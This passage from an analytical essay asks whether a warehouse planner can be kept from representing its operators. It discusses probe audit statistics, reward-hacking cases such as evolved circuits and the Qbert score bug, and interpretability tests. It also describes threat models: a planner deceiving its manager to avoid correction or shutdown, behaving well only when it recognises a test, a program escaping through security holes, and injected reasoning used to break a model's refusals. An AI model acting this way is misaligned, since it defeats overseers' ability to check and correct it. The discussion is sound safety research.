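A probe can pass a positive control and still miss the entity the engineer is looking for, because the control may be a much stronger signal. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotional responses to audio, reports a clean negative result from physiological recordings in which the positive controls passed. A later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect in an individual. The same statistical reasoning applies to probes of a network.

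To find out how much a null result rules out, researchers can plant effects of several sizes and record how often the method finds each one. *CleanScore* (2026) does this for a test of whether language models have an unfair advantage on published benchmark questions. With 100 questions, the test never detected an advantage of ten percentage points or less, and detected one of twenty points only 4% of the time. For the slow picker, the engineer could delay shelves by one, three or ten ticks in the training logs of separate planners, then report the smallest delay that the probe reliably detects. If that is three ticks, the engineer can report a null result as "no sign of any picker who delays shelves by three ticks or more", which is much more useful than "no sign of a picker".

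#### Planted facts and a counted miss rate

The same approach gives the sensitivity that Bayes' rule needs. The engineer trains a number of small planners, plants a different outside fact in each, and gives them to a colleague who doesn't know what to look for. If the colleague misses none of n planted facts, the highest miss rate m that is still compatible with this at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly m ≈ 3/n

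If the method misses none of the planted facts in 30 trials, its miss rate is probably below about 10%, which corresponds to the 90% sensitivity in the first example. Three misses in 30 would raise that limit to about 24%. Each trial needs a separate planner with its own planted fact, because running 30 problems through one planner with one planted fact tests only once whether the method finds planted facts.

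Finding nothing in a small number of trials does not rule out a high true rate. Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that excused a harmful request into OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, to see whether the model would stop refusing. It still refused all seven requests, but by the rule above, zero out of seven is compatible with the model giving in up to about 43% of the time. In a later experiment with excuses of graded strength, the strongest ones changed the answer for six requests out of ten, which is above the 43% limit. Such a bound holds only for the conditions tested, so it does not cover stronger interventions.

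It also matters that the colleague doesn't know what was planted. Sheshadri and colleagues also used a language model that had been told the planted behaviour to measure what fraction of each auditing tool's outputs were strong evidence for it. They note that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than coming up with the right hypothesis. If the person who planted the inspector also decides whether the search found it, the miss rate will look too low.

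The largest doubt is whether planted facts resemble natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results on planted behaviours can vary significantly with how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviours that arise on their own. The engineer can reduce this doubt by planting facts the way real ones would enter, such as through late shelves in the logs or a preference in the ratings. Even then, a 10% miss rate on planted facts probably understates the miss rate on real ones.

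#### Methods that fail for different reasons

Planted facts can also show whether several methods are independent, because the engineer can check whether they miss the same ones.

Even two different methods, such as a probe and an autoencoder, will both miss a representation that appears only at layer 5 or only during a breakdown if they both read layer 3 on ordinary shifts. The engineer would do better to vary the inputs and layers as well, and to include a method that doesn't read activations, such as comparing the schedules of twin planners.

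#### Evidence about what could get in

The prior of 0.30 used so far was arbitrary, and the choice of prior often affects our final confidence more than the probe does. The table shows the results of Bayes' rule for three priors, again with a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Probability before the search | After a negative result, 15% sensitivity | 30% sensitivity | 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.002 |
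| 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

If a planner is trained from scratch on generated problems and its score is computed entirely from the supplied world model, a prior near 0.02 that it represents the manager might be reasonable. The engineer could defend that prior by checking that every route for outside information is closed. Even without a probe, this planner is less likely to represent the manager than one that starts at 0.30 and is then searched with 90% sensitivity and no detection. The prior for representing a bug in the scoring script would have to be higher, because the script shapes the training of every planner.

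The probability that a fine-tuned language model's weights contain some representation of managers is, if anything, higher than 0.95. Even starting from 0.95, a search with 90% sensitivity that found nothing would lower the probability only to 0.67, so the engineer should first suspect that the search missed it.

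## Would a planner without such features be confined?

Suppose the engineer does a perfect search, covering every layer and every input, and finds no feature for the manager, the server, the training script or anything else outside the supplied world model. The planner's reasoning is then confined, more or less by definition. The company also wants to know whether the planner's behaviour is independent of those things. Confined reasoning doesn't guarantee this, because selection can fit a system to parts of reality that the system doesn't represent.

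### Circuits that used their surroundings

The clearest cases come from electronic circuits, not planners. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a genetic algorithm to configure a reconfigurable chip to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Each design was a string of 1,800 bits that configured 100 logic cells. The algorithm scored 50 designs at a time and bred the next 50 from the best, with random changes. Each cell responds within nanoseconds, far too fast to time such slow tones on its own, and Thompson gave the circuit no clock. After about 4,100 generations, the best design distinguished the tones without visible errors.

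Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered, and only 32 did. A few of those had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when Thompson held them constant. They may have influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. When Thompson loaded the design onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. The circuit also made some errors when the chip was roughly 12°C warmer or 8°C cooler than its usual temperature during evolution.

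In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator from ten transistors. The score rewarded a strong output signal even if it was only noise, because evolution otherwise never got started. Some high-scoring circuits turned out to be radios that amplified signals from nearby computers, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Those signals had to stay steady for only the two milliseconds of each measurement. In earlier experiments, some circuits stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope that measured them, because they had been using it as a path to zero volts. They depended on the oscilloscope even though nothing in them represented an observer.

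A probe would find something in the radio, since its voltages follow the computers' signals. Thompson's circuit is a harder case because the peculiarities of that patch of silicon were the same in every trial. A probe would have nothing to compare, as with the identity of the warehouse's only server.

In both experiments the score came from measuring a physical device. Thompson's run involved about 250,000 such measurements, and selection favoured any physical effect that raised the score, whether or not anyone had thought of it. A planner scored only inside its formal model mostly lacks this physical feedback. Its score comes from arithmetic that should give the same result on any working chip, so a quirk of the silicon can't normally improve a schedule. Bird and Layzell argue that a new kind of sensor practically can't evolve in simulation, because the programmer has to specify beforehand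 how the environment can affect the device. When they simulated some of their successful oscillators, including all the stray capacitance they expected, the simulated circuits didn't oscillate.

This is a good reason to score planners inside the model. A time limit on the search weakens this reason because the score then depends on the server's speed again.

### A bug worth a million points

Bird and Layzell's argument concerns the simulated environment, but the simulator is itself a real program and can have bugs. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks to play Atari games with an evolution strategy. At each step, the algorithm made 798 copies of the network, added different random noise to each copy's weights, played a game with each, and moved the weights towards the 50 best copies:

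θ_new = θ + σ Σ wⱼ εⱼ

Here θ is the list of weights, εⱼ is the noise in the j-th best copy, wⱼ is larger for better copies, and σ sets the size of the step.

In Qbert, a game about jumping between platforms, one network completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers didn't know, the game didn't advance to the next level, but the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million.

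This network received only images of the screen, and the training procedure used only the scores. Nobody probed it for a representation of the game's program or programmers, but it didn't need one, because training didn't distinguish the bug from the rest of the game.

In the warehouse, the equivalent would be a simulator that fails to check whether two robots swap cells. A planner trained on it could learn to schedule such swaps, even if its features represent only robots and cells, and the real robots would collide. The engineer can catch this by checking schedules with a separate program written from the formal rules. If the mistake is in the rules themselves, the schedule will pass this check too.

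### Selection without a self-model

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* is Byrnes's proposal for a system that doesn't identify itself in its world model. One commenter objected that evolution has no self-model either, yet it behaves as if it were preserving itself and acquiring resources, by filling the world with more things that evolve.

Byrnes replied by distinguishing two kinds of optimisation: selection, as when bacteria come across a useful mutation by chance and it spreads, and foresight, as when a person chooses a useful action the first time by predicting its result. Byrnes considers foresight about the real world much more dangerous, and only foresight needs a world model. Byrnes seems right about the degree of danger, but concedes that selection through real consequences can happen in a system with no world model.

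The training method partly determines how much of reality this selection can exploit. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, a later post, Byrnes considers a network whose computations happen to disturb the computer's memory and change the network's recorded error. Let f(θ) be the error that the intended program would calculate, and F(θ) the error that the machine stores. Backpropagation, the usual way of training neural networks, uses the program's equations to calculate how each weight affects the error, so it follows the slope of f and has no systematic tendency to keep or improve a trick that only lowers F. Trial and error follows F because it keeps whatever produced a low recorded error.

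Training by reward is a form of trial and error in this respect because, although it may use backpropagation to adjust the network, it takes the score as a stored number and makes the actions that preceded a high score more likely. A warehouse planner trained this way could learn to exploit a fault in the scoring machine. But an accidental memory fault that reliably improves the score seems very unlikely, and ordinary simulator bugs are a more pressing concern.

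Selection can also happen outside training. Another commenter on the oracle post pointed out that if organisations shut down some prediction projects and keep others, the survivors will tend to have whatever biases helped them survive. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies a related problem, in which an algorithm changes the inputs it later receives, as a recommendation system might by driving away some of its users. In the paper's experiments, adding meta-learning, an outer loop that adjusts how the system learns, could reveal a previously hidden incentive to cause such changes.

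A warehouse company could create such an outer loop unintentionally. Suppose it trains twenty planners on generated problems, tries each in the real warehouse for a month, and keeps the one with the best delivery figures. One planner happens to leave awkward orders until last. The customers who place those orders go elsewhere, the remaining orders are easier, and that planner gets the best figures. It has no feature for customers, and every score in its training came from the formal model, but the company selected it on real outcomes. Choosing one planner from twenty is weak selection compared with Thompson's 250,000 trials, but the effect would accumulate if the company bred each new generation of planners from the last winner.

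### Features that the planner doesn't use

The search can also mislead in the opposite direction, by finding a feature that doesn't influence the plans. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied this with rhyming couplets in 14 language models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They gave each model the first line of a couplet and trained linear probes on activations at the line break to predict the final word of the second line before the model wrote it. In the largest model of each family, the probes did clearly better at the line break than one token later.

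To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced activations from one run with activations from another, a method called activation patching. Suppose one first line ends in "fright" and an otherwise identical one ends in "fear". If inserting activations from the "fear" run at the line break of the "fright" run makes the second line rhyme with "fear", the inserted information is enough to change the rhyme.

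When the researchers replaced the activations in every layer at the line break, Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in 67% of its completions, compared with 0–7% for the other 13 models. The largest Qwen and Llama models instead relied on the rhyme word at the end of the first line, and replacing the activations there switched the rhyme about three quarters of the time. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and Ma and Rui acknowledge that inserted information can have an effect even if the model doesn't normally read it at that point.

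Qwen and Llama did use the rhyme, but from a different place. So if an engineer found a representation of the manager at one layer and patching that layer didn't change the schedules, they would have to patch the other layers and positions before concluding that the planner ignores the manager.

Another approach is to remove the information. If w is a probe's direction and h is the activations, then

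h̃ = h − (w · h / w · w) w

gives activations on which that probe scores every input the same. A new probe may still find the property in another direction. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore repeated the removal until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common answer. They applied this to the last layer of BERT, an older language model, and measured how well it could still predict words. Its accuracy before removal was about 94%.

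| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probes could detect where phrases start, but removing this information did no damage. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removing the property, though six is too few to establish much.

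In this test, BERT's input included the words it was predicting. When the researchers hid those words, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. The information may have been slightly useful after all. BERT may also have used it in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest.

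Removal tests whether the network needs the information, while patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour. As Barez and colleagues note, the removal test assumes that the procedure really erases the property. That assumption can fail, because in Othello-GPT, erasing every linear trace of whether a piece is black could leave "mine or yours" and "whose turn it is" intact, and the network could still work out the colour from them.

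*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model designed to avoid the problem. The model calculates its output as an exact sum of contributions from known concepts and a remainder. In a planner built this way, the engineer could read off how much a "manager" concept contributed to each move, but would still have to search the remainder.

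A planner with an unused feature for its manager isn't confined under the strict definition, even though the feature doesn't affect its schedules. The company should still care about the feature, because later training on the manager's ratings could teach the planner to use it, and the planner would have less to learn than one without the feature. Steering experiments on evaluation awareness have already shown that changing the activation of such a feature can change what a language model does.

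### Absent now, present later

Even a perfect search applies only to one version of the planner and to the inputs it covers. The Qbert network was the same in all 30 of its test games, but it got a low score in 22 of them because the starting conditions differed slightly. Someone who watched three of its games would have had about a 39% chance of seeing only low scores.

A larger or better-trained planner may also work in a qualitatively different way. In Ma and Rui's experiment, replacing activations at the line break never changed the rhyme in the versions of Gemma-3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters. It did in the version with 27 billion, which no one could have predicted from the smaller versions' results. A more skilled planner can also reach new parts of the simulator. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that a standard Atari simulator treated any score above a million in the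 game Montezuma's Revenge as a reward of minus one million. No earlier learner had come close to scoring high enough to trigger this.

People disagree about whether further training would lead a network to reason about the outside world when nothing rewards it for doing so. In the comments on *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, one reader argued that it could, because a general ability to plan might be the simplest way to do well in training. Byrnes answered that if the task requires no planning about the real world, a network that can't do such planning should be simpler still. This answer is more convincing for the systems Byrnes had in mind, which only predict data, than for a planner, which already has to look for actions that lead to a goal. The planner lacks knowledge of the outside world, so retraining it on real order logs or on the manager's ratings would be a larger step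 than it looks.

The company may also connect the planner to other software. Suppose the planner proposes ten schedules, and a language model picks the one the manager is most likely to approve and writes a covering note. The planner can be as confined as before, but the combined system now chooses schedules for their effect on the manager. Byrnes similarly argues that proving a predictive world model safe would be only a tiny step towards proving the safety of the larger AI that contains it.

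People can complete the same kind of loop. Byrnes imagines a system that predicts share prices while its owners secretly read its predictions. They buy when it expects a rise, which pushes the price up, and do nothing when it expects a fall. Its predictions of a rise therefore come true more often, and it gradually stops predicting falls. The system has learned a pattern that its owners created, though it has no information about them.

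### Damage to what the model omits

A plan can also do harm by accident. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, define a side effect as any change in the real world that the plan causes and the goal didn't explicitly call for. A planner can't account for a side effect that its model can't describe. Suppose a warehouse planner's model includes only robots, shelves and orders, and the fastest schedule sends robots close behind the packing station all afternoon. The picker working there, who isn't in the model, could step back into a robot and be hurt.

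In one example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil that blocks a beaver and a raccoon. The truck's goal mentions only the factory, but the model represents the oil and how it affects the animals. A planning algorithm can therefore look for a route that still lets the animals reach their own goals, or have the truck clean up a few cells. A simpler algorithm changes as few facts in the model as possible. Neither algorithm would work if the model left out the oil.

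This conflicts with confinement. To avoid hurting the picker, the planner needs the picker in its model, or at least a no-go area behind the packing station. But the planner can make plans about any person in its model. The no-go area seems the better choice where it is enough, because it protects the picker without giving the planner a model of how the picker behaves, though it requires the engineers to foresee the danger themselves.

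Klassen and colleagues also discuss having a planner offer several different plans and letting a person choose. A person who knows the warehouse may notice a danger that the model can't represent. But if the company then trained the planner on those choices, human approval would again be part of the score.

### What confinement would still prevent

A confined planner could cause accidents and exploit bugs, but it couldn't make a plan that depends on predicting its operators. For example, it couldn't produce a month of tidy schedules to get the manager to stop reading them, or hide an unwanted move where the manager was unlikely to look. Many of the worst scenarios in AI safety involve plans like these, in which a system anticipates that people will try to correct it or switch it off and acts first to prevent it.

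Selection could in principle produce the same behaviour without foresight, but it would usually need a reward at each step. Suppose deceiving the manager takes five unusual choices, each with a 1% chance of happening by accident, and is rewarded only if all five occur in the same attempt. If the choices are independent, all five will occur about once in ten billion attempts. A planner that could predict the manager might find the plan on its first attempt.

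One commenter on the oracle post disputed how much safety this provides. The commenter imagined a program that knows only about computer memory and tries to fill it with zeros. It stumbles on a security hole that lets it overwrite other programs' memory, then finds a way to use the network, and eventually jams the world's communications. The program needs no foresight because each step produces more zeros. The commenter admits that this would take a lot of luck. The program would also have to keep learning from its lucky accidents while in use. A planner with frozen weights and no memory between problems can't do that, but the company could have the same effect by retraining it on the results.

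Confinement would also make tests easier to trust. A planner with no representation of testing can't decide to behave well because someone is checking it. Its failures can still depend on the conditions of the test, as with the circuits that needed the oscilloscope. The company would therefore have to test it on realistic orders, with the same software and hardware it will use in service. The failure rate in those tests would be a fair estimate of the rate in service, which nobody can assume for a planner that recognises a test.
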